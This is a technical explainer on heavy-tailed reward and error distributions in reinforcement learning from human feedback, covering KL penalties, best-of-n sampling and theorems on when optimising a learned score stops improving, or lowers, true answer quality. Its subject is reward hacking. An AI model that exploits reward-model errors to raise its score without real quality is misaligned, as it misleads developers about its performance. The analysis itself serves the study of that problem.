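# Heavy-tailed reward and loss distributions in reinforcement learning from human feedback

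## Background: learned rewards, limits on optimisation, and heavy tails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers, use them to fit a second model that gives each answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The score only approximates what people want, and for some answers it is far too high. If such answers are extremely rare, training on the score can still improve the language model. If they are not rare enough (a heavy tail), training can raise the average score without limit by making the model produce them more often, while its answers get no better overall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) named this outcome after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure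 once it becomes a target.

### Training on a learned score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on example instructions and responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing text. Annotators then compare answers, and the developer fits a *reward model* to their choices. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method became standard around the release of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

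Annotators usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one rather than grading each, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The reward model has to convert many such choices into one score per answer. This is usually done with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and the standard set-up sets no upper limit on scores.

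In this setting the language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. A whole answer receives a single score, so each prompt involves one decision and one reward. The *base policy*, written π₀, is the model before optimisation starts.

RLHF is now one stage of a longer process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the two methods share the objective set out below and differ only in the source of the reward. The mathematics of the objective therefore applies to both, but an automatic checker's errors may be quite different from a reward model's.

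### The KL penalty and best-of-n sampling

A reward model learns from answers that some early policy produced, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as the reason for the most common safeguard, a penalty on distance from the starting point. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's outputs:

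KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a policy produces only the top-scoring 0.1% of the base policy's outputs and keeps their relative probabilities the same, each of those outputs becomes 1,000 times as likely, so the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

Writing U for the *proxy score*, the number that training maximises, the objective is to choose π so as to maximise

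E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here β is a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which limits how far optimisation can raise the score. Developers can instead set a *KL budget*, the maximum number of nats by which the policy may diverge, and some adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

The penalised problem has an exact solution. It multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential factor and rescales, an operation known as *exponential tilting*:

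π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π₀[exp(U/β)]

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the tilted policy π\* uniquely maximises the objective, which equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*) for any policy π. Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π\*, so the best attainable value is β·log Z. The proof assumes that Z is finite, and much of the theory of heavy-tailed reward starts from the cases where it is not. Practical algorithms only approximate this objective, so a particular training run may not reach the tilted policy.

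*Best-of-n sampling* optimises the same score without changing any weights. It draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score, so every prompt requires n generations. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores, as a larger 1/β does in training.

### Score, quality and error

Let V be *true quality*, meaning what the designers want more of, and let X be the *error*, the proxy score minus true quality. Then

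U = V + X

holds by definition and assumes nothing. The assumptions come in with claims about how X is distributed over outputs and whether it depends on V. Many of the theorems take the two to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate this.

When V and X are independent and normally distributed, the damage from X depends on its variance. Tilting raises the average of V by Var(V)/β and the average of U by (Var(V) + Var(X))/β. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, it accounts for nine tenths of the apparent gain. The remaining tenth is a real improvement in quality, and it keeps growing as β falls.

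Variance is a much poorer guide when the errors fall on rare outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model in which good outputs have true quality 0, bad outputs have true quality −1, and the judge mistakenly gives the bad ones a positive score. Suppose that score is 1 and the base policy produces a bad output once in a thousand tries. The judge's mean squared error is then 0.004, which would look excellent in any validation on ordinary outputs. Tilting with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to roughly 96%. The small average error does not prevent this, because optimisation moves probability to outputs with high scores, and those may be so rare under the base policy that they barely affect the average.

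The example has only two levels of score. With a continuous range of scores, the question is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, which the upper tail of X describes.

### Light and heavy tails

In probability theory, a distribution is *light-tailed* if a decaying exponential bounds its upper tail, so that P(X > x) ≤ C·exp(−tx) for some positive C and t and all large x. Otherwise it is *heavy-tailed*. Equivalently, X is heavy-tailed if and only if its moment generating function, E[exp(tX)], is infinite for every t > 0.

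This second test connects the definition to the KL penalty, since the constant Z is the moment generating function of the score at t = 1/β. Normal scores give a finite Z at any β. Exponential scores with decay rate λ give a finite Z only when β exceeds 1/λ, so even a light tail does not guarantee a solution for every β. With heavy-tailed scores, both Z and the attainable value β·log Z are infinite, however large β is.

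The table compares one distribution from each common family. Its last two columns give the values that a draw exceeds one time in a thousand and one time in a million, measured in standard deviations above the mean so that differences in variance don't affect the comparison.

| Distribution | P(X > x) for large x | Tail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | roughly exp(−x²/2) | light | 3.1 | 4.8 |
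| Exponential | exp(−x) | light | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | exp(−√x) | heavy | 10.2 | 42 |
| Log-normal | roughly exp(−(log x)²/2) | heavy | 9.4 | 53 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | x⁻³ | heavy | 9.8 | 114 |

At one in a thousand, the three heavy-tailed rows have almost the same value, with the Weibull slightly highest. At one in a million, the Pareto value is nearly three times the Weibull value. A ranking of tails based only on moderately rare outputs can therefore be wrong. Weibull distributions are heavy-tailed for shapes below 1 and light-tailed from 1 upwards. The log-normal is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite, whereas a Pareto variable has infinite variance when α ≤ 2 and an infinite mean when α ≤ 1.

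Three narrower classes recur in the literature:

- A *power-law* tail falls like x^(−α), and a smaller α means a heavier tail.
- A non-negative variable is *subexponential* if the sum of two independent draws is, for large x, twice as likely to exceed x as a single draw. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and the usual heavy-tailed families all satisfy it.
- A *sub-Weibull* variable with parameter θ satisfies P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K.

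Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, grade tails on the sub-Weibull scale, where θ = 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, θ = 1 to exponential tails, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. The log-normal and Pareto distributions fall off too slowly to meet the sub-Weibull bound for any θ. Statisticians who work with such bounds call the case θ = 1 "sub-exponential", which is nearly the opposite of the term's definition in the list.

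### Sums and maxima

Large totals arise differently on either side of the exponential boundary. If two independent standard normal draws add up to 10, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely, in probability density, as 10 and 0. For two exponential draws, every split of a given total is equally likely. For two Pareto draws with α = 3 and a total of 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 400,000 times as likely as 50 and 50. When draws are heavy-tailed, a large total usually comes from one very large draw and one ordinary one.

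A proxy score is a sum of this kind, with quality V and error X as its two terms. If both have normal tails, a very high score tends to come partly from each. If X has a much heavier tail than V, a very high score most likely comes from ordinary quality and a very large error.

Best-of-n sampling selects the sample with the highest reward, and maxima have a limit theory comparable to the central limit theorem for averages. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution, shifted and rescaled by suitable amounts that depend on n. If this rescaled maximum converges to a non-trivial distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three types.

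| Limit law | P(rescaled maximum ≤ z) | Example | Typical size of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−z)) | standard normal | about √(2·log n) |
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−z)) | Weibull, shape k | about (log n)^(1/k) |
| Fréchet | exp(−z^(−α)), z > 0 | Pareto | about n^(1/α) |
| Reversed Weibull | exp(−(−z)^α), z < 0 | uniform, beta | approaches a fixed ceiling |

Increasing the number of samples n from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √(2·log n) by 1.4 and the typical maximum of a Pareto variable with α = 3 by 4.6.

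Only heavy-tailed distributions with power-law-like tails have maxima that follow the Fréchet law. The log-normal and the Weibull with shape below 1 are also heavy-tailed, but their maxima follow the Gumbel law, so scores in the Gumbel class are not necessarily light-tailed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a convenient shorthand when it matches light tails to the Gumbel law and heavy tails to the Fréchet law.

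### Reading a tail from data

Most of the empirical work on reward models relies on two graphical tools. The first, the *Q-Q plot* (quantile–quantile plot), sets the sorted observations, on the vertical axis, against the values expected at the same ranks under a reference distribution. A straight line means that the data have the reference shape, and an upward bend at the right-hand end means that their upper tail is heavier. Exponential data bend upwards against a normal reference even though they are light-tailed, so such a bend does not establish that a tail is heavy. An exponential reference separates the two cases, because light tails stay straight or bend downwards against it, while heavy tails get steeper without limit.

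The *Hill estimator* assumes a power law and estimates its exponent. It takes the k largest observations and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next largest value below them:

H(k) = (1/k)·Σ log(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), for i = 1 to k

The logarithm of the ratio of a Pareto variable to its minimum is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α, so H(k) estimates 1/α. Analysts plot H(k) for many values of k and look for a plateau. A curve that never levels off is evidence against a power law but does not rule out a log-normal. Adding a constant to every observation also changes the estimate, because it changes the ratios between observations. This matters for reward models fitted to comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary.

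Both tools extrapolate from the sampled scores to rarer outputs. A sample of 30,000 scores will probably contain no output as rare as one in a million, and training can make far rarer outputs more likely.

### What "heavy-tailed" can mean for a language model

Strictly speaking, no reward model has a heavy-tailed score distribution. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context can produce only finitely many outputs, so the scores have a maximum, all their moments are finite, and Z is finite for every β. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this to guarantee that the tilted policy always exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

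Only the scores that the optimiser can reach affect optimisation. An output with base probability q starts to dominate the tilted policy once its score exceeds the typical score by about β·log(1/q). At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million output needs a lead of only 1.4 points. If scores follow a power law out to that region and flatten beyond it, the optimiser at first behaves as it would under a true heavy tail, and the ceiling only limits how high the score can eventually go. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 seldom gets past the top few thousandths of the base policy's outputs, so the shape of the tail further out hardly affects it.

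The tail of the reward distribution also depends on both the reward model and the sampling policy. The same reward model can produce differently shaped score distributions for random token strings and for fluent answers from a chat model. The proofs about RLHF concern outputs drawn from the base policy.

Researchers in this field measure the tails of different quantities, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about another. The distribution of scores over outputs, U, is the easiest to observe, since anyone with the two models can sample answers and score them. The theorems on when outcomes are good or bad mostly concern the distribution of errors over outputs, X, which nobody can observe without knowing the true quality, V. Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as a strong indication of light-tailed errors, though they note that V and X could both be heavy-tailed and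 cancel, which they consider unusual. Heavy-tailed scores do not prove that errors are heavy-tailed, because the heavy tail may come from quality itself.

The Bradley–Terry loss assigns one number to each labelled pair of answers. The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the annotator's preferred answer much higher than the rejected one, and roughly equal to the score gap when it scores the rejected answer much higher. If the rejected answer scores 10 points above the preferred one, for example, the loss is about 10. A heavy tail in these losses indicates that the model's scores strongly contradict the labels on some pairs, whether because of annotators' mistakes, real differences of opinion or faults in the model. The pairs were collected before optimisation began, and the distribution of their losses does not determine how the scores behave on outputs that only a strongly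 optimised policy would produce.

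## Proofs about what a very high score reveals

Optimising a score makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so how much it helps depends on how good those outputs are. A simple model of optimisation keeps only the base policy's outputs that score at least a threshold t. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could describe a satisficing agent, which chooses at random among acceptable actions. A higher threshold means stronger optimisation. Keeping the top fraction α of outputs gives a KL divergence of log(1/α) nats from the base policy.

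The proofs follow the average quality of the outputs that remain, E[V | U ≥ t], as t rises. If quality V and error X are independent, and V has density f under the base policy, this average is

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v·f(v)·P(X ≥ t − v) dv / ∫ f(v)·P(X ≥ t − v) dv

An output of quality v passes the threshold t only if its error X is at least t − v. If error is independent of quality, the threshold therefore multiplies the density at each quality level by P(X ≥ t − v), which never falls as v rises. So the threshold cannot lower average quality, however heavy the tail of the error.

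The worst possible result is that selection achieves nothing. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* calls this catastrophic by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, where a network trained on a new task loses its skill at an old one but does not become much worse than random. Unlimited harm to V would require error and quality to be dependent.

### Heavy-tailed error: quality returns to its average

Whether selecting high-scoring outputs improves quality depends on how steeply the probability of passing the threshold, P(X ≥ t − v), rises with quality v. Take a threshold of 1,000 and two outputs whose qualities differ by 5. If the error X is exponential with mean 1, the better output is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to pass. If the error follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, the better output is only 1.5% more likely to pass. In the Pareto case, almost every output that passes does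 so because of a huge error, and a huge error is nearly as likely for a mediocre output as for a good one.

Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues makes this precise. It assumes that

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, so that a large sum of two draws usually comes from one large draw;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, meaning that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p > 1.

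Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V], the average quality of the base policy. The proof splits the range of V into four regions, using a function h(t) that grows without limit but slowly enough that P(X > t − h(t)) and P(X > t) become almost equal.

| Quality V | Why the region does not move the average |
|---|---|
| Below −h(t) | V has a finite mean, so this region contributes almost nothing, and selection makes it rarer still |
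| From −h(t) to h(t) | The chance of passing is nearly the same throughout, so V keeps its original distribution |
| From h(t) to t − h(t) | Passing takes a fairly large V and a fairly large X together, which is much less likely than one very large X |
| Above t − h(t) | V reaches the threshold almost unaided, which its lighter tail makes too rare to matter |

As t grows, the region around zero comes to hold nearly all the outputs that pass, and its average tends to E[V].

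The last region explains why the theorem requires p > 1. An output that passes on quality alone has V of about t or more, so even a small share of such outputs can raise the average a lot. Suppose V and X are both Pareto, with exponents 3.5 and 3. At a threshold of 10,000, only about 1% of the passing outputs owe their score to quality, but they add about 140 to average quality. As the threshold rises, average quality grows without limit, even though a typical passing output gets no better. For two Pareto distributions, the theorem's condition holds only when V's exponent exceeds X's by more than 1.

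### Error lighter than every exponential: quality keeps rising

Theorem 6 also assumes independence but requires the error X to have a very light tail, meaning that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t increases. Normal errors meet this condition. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | U > t] then grows without limit, however light or heavy V's own tail is.

The proof is short. Choose any quality level c, and compare outputs with V below c to outputs with V above c + 1. The lower group needs an error of more than t − c to pass, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for every member of the higher group. Among the outputs that pass, the ratio of the lower group to the higher one is therefore at most

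[P(X > t − c)/P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c)/P(V > c + 1)]

The second factor is fixed, and the first tends to zero by assumption. With standard normal error, the first factor is about 1/40,000 when t − c − 1 equals 10. Better outputs in the lower group are also more likely to be selected, so that group's average cannot fall as the group shrinks. The overall average must therefore eventually exceed c, for any choice of c.

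Quality can still rise slowly. When quality and error are both normally distributed, quality makes up the same fixed share of the gain in score as under exponential tilting.

### Between the two theorems

Exponential tails do not meet the conditions of either theorem. If X is exponential with rate λ, then P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) equals e^(−λ) at every t, so the ratio does not tend to zero, and X is not subexponential either. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the exponential case when quality lies between a fixed minimum and maximum.

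Their result depends on how fast the logarithm of the error's density p falls,

ψ(x) = −(d/dx) log p(x)

For a given score s, one more unit of quality means one less unit of error, and when s is high, the smaller error is about e^ψ(s) times as likely. For normal error with standard deviation σ, ψ(x) is x/σ², which grows without limit. For Laplace error with scale b, which has exponential tails on both sides, ψ(x) is 1/b at every positive x. For Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, ψ(x) is approximately (ν + 1)/x for large x and tends to zero.

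Theorem 3.3 in the paper states that if ψ(x) tends to a limit λ as x grows, then the average quality of outputs with score s satisfies

E[V | U = s] → E[V·exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)]

as s grows. The right-hand side is the average of V after exponential tilting by V itself, with λ in the place of 1/β. Three outcomes follow:

- If λ is infinite, as with normal error, average quality tends to its maximum.
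- If λ is positive and finite, as with Laplace error, it settles on a plateau between the base average and the maximum.
- If λ is zero, as with Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors, it returns to the base average.

This theorem conditions on a score of exactly s, while Theorems 5 and 6 condition on a score above t. The limits agree because the average over scores above t is an average of the averages at each exact score above t.

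Average quality can plateau even when quality has no maximum. If quality V is standard normal and error X is exponential with mean 1, selection multiplies the density of V by e^v below the threshold, which shifts the mean of the normal curve from 0 to 1. Average quality therefore levels off at 1, although outputs with V far above 1 exist. So a light-tailed error does not guarantee unlimited improvement, even when it is independent of quality.

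### An example with good and bad outputs

Let V be 0 for a bad output and 1 for a good one, with equal probability, and let the score be V plus an independent error with density p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with score s is good are p(s − 1)/p(s). These odds are exp(s − ½) for standard normal error, e for Laplace error of scale 1 when s is at least 1, and [(3 + s²)/(3 + (s − 1)²)]² for Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom.

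| Error | P(V = 1) at score 2 | At score 5 | At score 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.82 | 0.99 | about 1 | 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

At a score of 2 the three rows are close, with the heavy-tailed Student-t error slightly ahead of the Laplace. Under Student-t error, the chance that an output is good peaks at 0.76, at a score of about 2.3, which roughly one output in ten exceeds. Above that score the chance falls, but slowly, because for power-law error the remaining advantage over the base average at score s is about (ν + 1)·Var(V)/s, which is 1/s in this example.

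Gui and colleagues also identify exactly which error distributions allow a higher score to indicate lower quality. If log p is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, average quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of V. Otherwise, average quality can fall as the score rises for some pair of quality levels. No heavy-tailed density has a concave logarithm, so every heavy-tailed error distribution can produce such a decline.

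Very few heavy-tailed errors are enough to make a very high score uninformative. Suppose the error is standard normal except for one output in a million, which receives a Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom. The chance that an output is good reaches 0.99 at a score of 6, then drops to 0.87 at 7 and 0.63 at 8, and approaches 0.5 as the score rises further. Only about one output in seven million scores above 6, so any practical sample from the base policy would show no sign of the heavy tail. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if any fixed share of power-law errors is mixed into normal or exponential ones, the limit at high scores is the base average. A smaller share only delays the decline.

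### Correlation among the top scores: weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead measure success by the correlation between V and U among the top fraction α of outputs by score. They call a correlation near zero *weak* Goodhart, because pushing the score higher has become useless, and a negative correlation *strong* Goodhart, because doing so has become harmful. Most of their theorems assume that V and X are independent.

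If quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold. Average quality then levels off at about 0.90 if the mean error is 0.1, and about 0.58 if the mean error is 1. If quality and error are both normal, the correlation tends to zero extremely slowly, roughly like 1/(ε·√(2·log(1/α))), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of quality.

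When error follows a power law, quality and score are negatively correlated among the outputs that pass the threshold. For example, if the tail exponent is 3, errors above a large value x average 1.5x. With a threshold of 100, an output of quality 0 needs an error of at least 100 to pass, so its expected score is 150. An output of quality 1 needs an error of only 99, so its expected score is 1 + 148.5 = 149.5. The worse outputs that pass therefore score slightly higher on average. In the limit of small errors, the correlation can reach about −½ for tail exponents near 3. As selection becomes stricter still, the correlation stays negative but approaches zero, and average quality returns to its base value.

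These results suggest a rule of thumb that, when quality is bounded and error follows a power law, the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between V and U over all outputs. This is the ratio ε written in terms of ρ, and it gives an order of magnitude rather than a guarantee. For normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang put the corresponding threshold at about exp(−1/(2ε²)).

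| Correlation over all outputs | Smallest safe fraction, power-law error | Smallest safe fraction, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.99995 | 1% | effectively no limit |

If a reward model's error follows a power law, a correlation of 0.99, which would be outstanding in any validation, would justify keeping only the top seventh of outputs.

The rule is too strict when quality also has a power-law tail. In one calculation with ε = 1/256, quality had tail exponent 6 and error had 2.5, and the harmful effect appeared only around the top one in four million outputs instead of the top one in 256. If quality has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 1, and a very high score becomes an excellent sign of high quality. If error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative before approaching zero only when the two exponents differ by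 more than 1, the same margin that Theorem 5 needs. With a smaller difference, the correlation approaches zero from above while average quality keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that a heavier error tail always turns the correlation negative, but the constant in their formula has the required sign only when the difference exceeds 1.

They could not analyse log-normal error, but their numerical calculations with uniform quality showed average quality rising, falling and then rising again to a new high. Theorem 5 covers this case, because the log-normal is subexponential and uniform quality is bounded, so it has no tail. Average quality must therefore end at its base value, and the second rise is either temporary or a numerical artefact.

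When quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation fades to zero even though average quality grows without limit. Later definitions therefore classify cases mainly by average quality. A case is *benign* if the correlation fades to zero but average quality still tends to its maximum, or to infinity if there is no maximum. It is *weak* if average quality stays below some level short of the maximum, and *strong* if average quality tends to its minimum.

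| Quality and error (independent) | Average quality in the limit | Name in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Name by average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal | infinite | weak | benign |
| Uniform, exponential | plateau | weak | weak |
| Uniform, power law | base average | strong | weak |

"Strong" thus has two incompatible meanings. It can mean that there is a negative correlation among the top scores, or that average quality falls to its minimum. Independent errors can cause the first but not the second, because keeping only scores above a threshold never lowers average quality below the base value.

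### When error depends on quality

Independence means that knowing how good an output is gives no information about the error in its score. Independence fails if the reward model scores competent answers accurately but nonsense erratically, or if it overrates a particular kind of bad answer.

Kwa and colleagues show that Theorem 6 can fail when the error depends on quality, even in an apparently mild way. Let quality V be standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4; otherwise, let it be zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every quality level, so the score is unbiased. If the error were independent of V, average quality would grow without limit as the score threshold rose. Instead, a score above 10 is about 6 × 10¹⁶ times as likely to come from an output with V between −1 and 1 and a large error as from one with V above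 10. The average quality of outputs scoring above 10 is only 0.57. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but it rises towards 1, because better outputs within the range −1 to 1 need smaller errors to reach a high score. The average stays bounded in either case, so the counterexample still holds.

The example works because the errors have a larger variance where quality is middling. Gui and colleagues prove a general version, which they summarise as "scale beats shift". Let quality be bounded, and let the error at quality v be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v), where σ is continuous and has a single highest point. As the score grows, average quality tends to the quality level at which σ is greatest. The reason appears in the log-likelihood of a score s given quality v:

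−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² + smaller terms

Quality enters through a term proportional to s, but the spread of the errors, σ, enters through a term proportional to s², which dominates when s is large. If σ is the same for all outputs, the s² term cancels and average quality tends to its maximum as s grows. Average quality also tends to its maximum if the best outputs have the most variable errors, but it tends to its minimum if the worst outputs do.

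The example with good and bad outputs shows how this changes the comparison between tails. The odds stay equal and the error families stay the same, but the scale of the errors on bad outputs doubles.

| Error, twice as wide for bad outputs | P(V = 1) at score 2 | At score 5 | At score 10 | At score 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.67 | 0.02 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Laplace | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.04 | about 0 |
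| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A very high score is now weaker evidence of quality under normal error than under power-law error, the reverse of the result under independence. With normal error, such a score is almost conclusive evidence that the output is bad, whereas under independence it was almost conclusive evidence that the output was good. Under the power law, the chance that the output is good falls only to 1/9, because doubling the scale of a tail with exponent 3 makes large errors 2³ = 8 times as common, however large they are. For a light tail, the corresponding ratio grows without limit as the errors get larger.

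When quality falls steadily as error rises, a lighter-tailed error can also lead to lower quality at the same high score. Suppose an output with error x has quality V = log P(X > x), so rarer errors go with worse outputs. V then has the same distribution, with mean −1, whatever the distribution of X. If X is exponential with mean 2, then V = −x/2 and the score is U = x + V = x/2, so an output that scores 100 has quality −100. If X is Pareto with exponent 3, an output that scores 100 has an error of about 114 and a quality of about −14.

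However, the two cases are equally harmful at the same level of rarity. About one output in 1.5 million scores above 100 in the Pareto case, compared with only one in e¹⁰⁰ in the exponential case. In both cases, quality at the threshold falls by one unit for each nat of selection. The lighter tail does more harm at a given score because outputs that reach that score are far rarer.

Dependence between error and quality can also make the damage unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which −V is exponential and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every quality level. The error has a power-law tail whose exponent is 4 at V = 0 and falls towards 3 as V decreases, so the tail is slightly heavier for worse outputs. The average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold then tends to minus infinity as the threshold rises. Comparing the error's mean and variance between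 good and bad outputs would not reveal this.

### Which claims about tails survive

Both simple conclusions about the error's overall tail require error and quality to be independent. Without independence, light-tailed error can drive quality to its minimum. Heavy-tailed error, instead of returning quality to the average, can leave it well below, as in the last table, or raise it to the maximum if only good outputs have heavy-tailed errors.

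The tail of quality still limits the average quality of the selected outputs, however quality and error depend on each other. If quality V is standard normal, the top 0.1% of outputs by score must have an average quality between about −3.4 and 3.4, because no group of that size can average better than the best 0.1% or worse than the worst 0.1%. This range widens as selection becomes stricter, and it widens much faster if V is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use a similar property of light-tailed quality in their results on KL penalties, where the argument for heavy-tailed error does not require independence.

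A comparison of tails at different quality levels also remains valid. When outputs are either good or bad, Bayes' rule gives

odds of good at score s = (base odds of good) · p₁(s)/p₀(s)

where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the score among good and bad outputs. This formula assumes nothing about the error. If the ratio p₁/p₀ tends to infinity, a very high score guarantees a good output; if it tends to zero, a very high score guarantees a bad one. Quality returns to its base average whenever the ratio tends to 1, which independent heavy-tailed error ensures but which can also happen without independence. Gui and colleagues derive an order of priority from the formula. The group with the heaviest tail dominates the extreme scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger scale has the advantage, and the difference in quality decides the matter only if the scales are equal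 too.

A sample of scores mixes the two groups together, so it can't show which one dominates the highest scores. Finding that out requires separate judgements of which high-scoring outputs are good.

Earlier experiments with small reward models found that true quality fell under strong optimisation. The scores that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, however, and light-tailed error that was independent of quality should have prevented the fall. They think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, perhaps because the features that produce large errors are also undesirable in themselves. They leave open two other explanations: a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models they tested, or the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavier-tailed errors.

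## Proofs about the KL penalty and other divergences

Selecting outputs by a score threshold changes everything a policy produces, so keeping only the top one in a billion of the base policy's outputs gives a KL divergence of about 21 nats. A policy that follows the base policy 99% of the time and produces these top outputs the other 1% diverges by only about 0.15 nats. If those outputs score high enough, this small change greatly raises the average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, such outputs always exist, however small the permitted divergence.

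### Theorem 1: a large gain in score for almost no divergence

Suppose the score U is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean. Theorem 1 states that for any target M and any ε > 0, some other distribution of scores has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the base distribution below ε.

To construct this distribution, the proof shifts the scores so that their base mean is zero, then picks a number c greater than M and a threshold t much larger than c. The base probability of a score above t is q(t) = P(U > t). The new distribution raises this probability to c/t and scales down the probability of scores at or below t to compensate. Relative probabilities within each of the two groups stay the same.

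The change moves a probability of c/t − q(t) from the lower group, whose average is below zero, to the upper group, whose average is above t. The new mean therefore exceeds

(c/t − q(t))·t = c − t·q(t)

Because U has a finite mean, t·q(t) tends to zero as t grows, so the new mean ends up above M.

The ratio of new to old probability is constant within each group, which makes the divergence easy to write down:

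KL = (c/t)·log((c/t)/q(t)) + (1 − c/t)·log((1 − c/t)/(1 − q(t)))

The second term is negative because the lower group has lost probability. The first is at most (c/t)·log(1/q(t)). The proof uses the heavy tail only to bound this logarithm. For any a > 0, q(t) > e^(−at) at arbitrarily large t, so log(1/q(t)) < at and the divergence is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence can be made smaller than any ε > 0.

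If a score U follows a Pareto distribution with P(U > t) = t⁻³, scores above 1,000 average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time therefore adds about 15 to its mean score, with only a small KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Scores made more likely | Base probability | New probability | Gain in mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
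| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

The rarer outputs give the same gain with about one five-hundredth of the divergence. A policy that scored above a million on 1% of its outputs would raise the average score by 15,000, with a divergence of 0.36 nats. The policy in the second row would also be hard to tell from the base policy by inspection, because a reviewer who read 10,000 of its answers would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

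Researchers in financial risk had already met a form of this problem when asking how large an expected loss could be if the true distribution lay within a given KL divergence of the assumed one. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows that if the assumed distribution is Pareto, log-normal or a heavy-tailed Weibull, any positive KL radius, however small, allows distributions with an infinite mean, so the worst-case expected loss is infinite and the analysis is useless. In RLHF, the score takes the place of the loss, and the optimiser searches for the distribution with the highest expected score, which corresponds to the worst case in the risk analysis.

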